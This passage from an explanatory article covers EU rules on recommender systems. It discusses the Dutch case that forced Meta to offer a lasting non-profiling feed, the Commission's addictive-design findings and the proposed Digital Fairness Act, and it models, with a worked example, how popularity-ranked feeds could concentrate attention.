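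In May 2026, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri thinks that a final win for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent across the EU, while a win for Meta might let the company restore the old design.

### Do people use the controls?

Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use this control now that they have it. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how people interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling, give explicit feedback or change other settings.

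Low use of Meta's alternative feed before 2026 would be hard to interpret. People might have left personalisation on because they liked it, because they never found the switch, or because they tried the alternative and the app switched them back.

The Dutch order allows a comparison between users in the Netherlands, who have had a lasting switch to a feed without profiling since January 2026, and users in other EU countries, who have not. If many more people in the Netherlands use that feed, the old design was probably keeping people from using it. Meta also kept about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March while it fixed bugs. If it chose them more or less at random, it has the data for a better comparison.

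As described earlier, Wayfair shoppers with personalised rankings returned fewer products than those who got bestsellers, and replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity-ranked list reduced engagement by 12% in simulations. The average user would therefore probably be worse off without personalisation. But Wayfair and the Netflix researchers decided who lost personalisation, and people who switch it off themselves are likely to differ from the average user. Someone who does so to spend less time on her phone would count a 12% fall in use as a success.

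People may also value control for its own sake. This could partly explain why the broader film recommendations described earlier, which came with interactive controls, increased satisfaction. The controls let people adjust the recommendations without giving them up, which may suit more people than an on/off switch.

Switching off a personalised feed doesn't stop a company from making inferences about someone. Milano and colleagues point out that collaborative filtering can build a fairly accurate profile of a person from limited data about her, as long as enough other people share theirs. The company can also learn something about her from her privacy settings.

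### Enforcement and new proposals in late 2026

In July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design, also under the Digital Services Act. Fabbri reports that the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *EU-Kommission verlangt grundlegende Änderungen von Instagram und Facebook* that the Commission wanted less personalised recommendations, effective limits on screen time and better tools for parents.

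The Commission's demands would change the feed for everyone, including people who never open the settings, while the lasting switch in the Dutch case helps people who already want a different feed. Changing everyone's feed makes sense if the feed weakens people's ability to decide when to stop, since a person who can't put the phone down is unlikely to look for a setting. It is harder to justify for people who enjoy their feeds and would say so on reflection.

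The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces resembles the one in the Digital Services Act but covers every business that deals with consumers online, including many that the current ban leaves out. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

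The proposal also covers autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it would mainly require companies to let people turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law.

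Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be off by default. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people choose whether to respond to consultations and the figure excludes those who opposed action. But if most people never change their settings, the default determines what they get.

The proposal also includes rules on AI agents that act for consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists agents among the areas where it is still unclear whether the proposal can protect people well. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and national governments still have to take positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

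### Could switching off personalisation concentrate attention?

Article 38 requires at least one version of the feed to work without profiling, but that version doesn't have to be chronological. Sorting by date works on a social network, where people have chosen accounts to follow, but less well in a shop, where few customers want to see the newest products first. A list ranked by popularity is an easy alternative that would satisfy the article, since it needs no personal data.

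If services did this, people who switched off personalisation would probably concentrate their attention on hits. This is an inference from the experiments and simulations described earlier, in which popularity-ranked lists produced more concentrated consumption than good personal recommendations. None of them tested a feed that a platform had introduced to comply with Article 38. The podcast lists in Spotify's control group also used age and gender, which might count as profiling. A list that ignored both could concentrate listening even more.

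The size of the effect depends heavily on how many people switch. Suppose that people with personal recommendations spread their viewing evenly over 100 titles, while people with the popularity-ranked list spread theirs evenly over the top 20. If x is the share of viewing by people who have switched off personalisation, then

HHI = 0.01 + 0.04 × x².

| Share of viewing without personalisation | HHI | Equivalent number of equally popular titles |
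|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.0104 | 96 |
| 50% | 0.0200 | 50 |
| 100% | 0.0500 | 20 |

If people who turn personalisation off account for 10% of viewing, concentration hardly changes. It would change much more if a law turned personalisation off by default and most people left it off.

Milano and colleagues note that a recommender may work less well if enough people opt out of tracking. With less data on individual tastes, it would tend to fall back on popular items, as Wayfair's system did when it had only seven days of each shopper's history. Even people who kept personalisation on might then be shown more popular items.

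Explanations can have a similar effect. If a service truthfully tells people that it is recommending an item because the item is popular, they may want it more. Milano and colleagues warn that the item's popularity could then reinforce itself, much as download counts did in the Music Lab experiment.

None of this is a reason to deny people the switch. A bestseller list is easy to understand and the same for everyone, and someone who prefers it for those reasons is exercising her autonomy even if her choice adds slightly to the concentration of attention. Attention also might not become more concentrated, since some personalised systems favour hits almost as strongly as a popularity-ranked list does.

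Services could also offer better alternatives to personalized recommendations. For example, a user could pick "documentaries" from a menu and get a random selection of well-reviewed ones without being profiled. The list would suit her less well than a good personalized one, but she would know why each film was on it, and the next person who picked documentaries would see different films.
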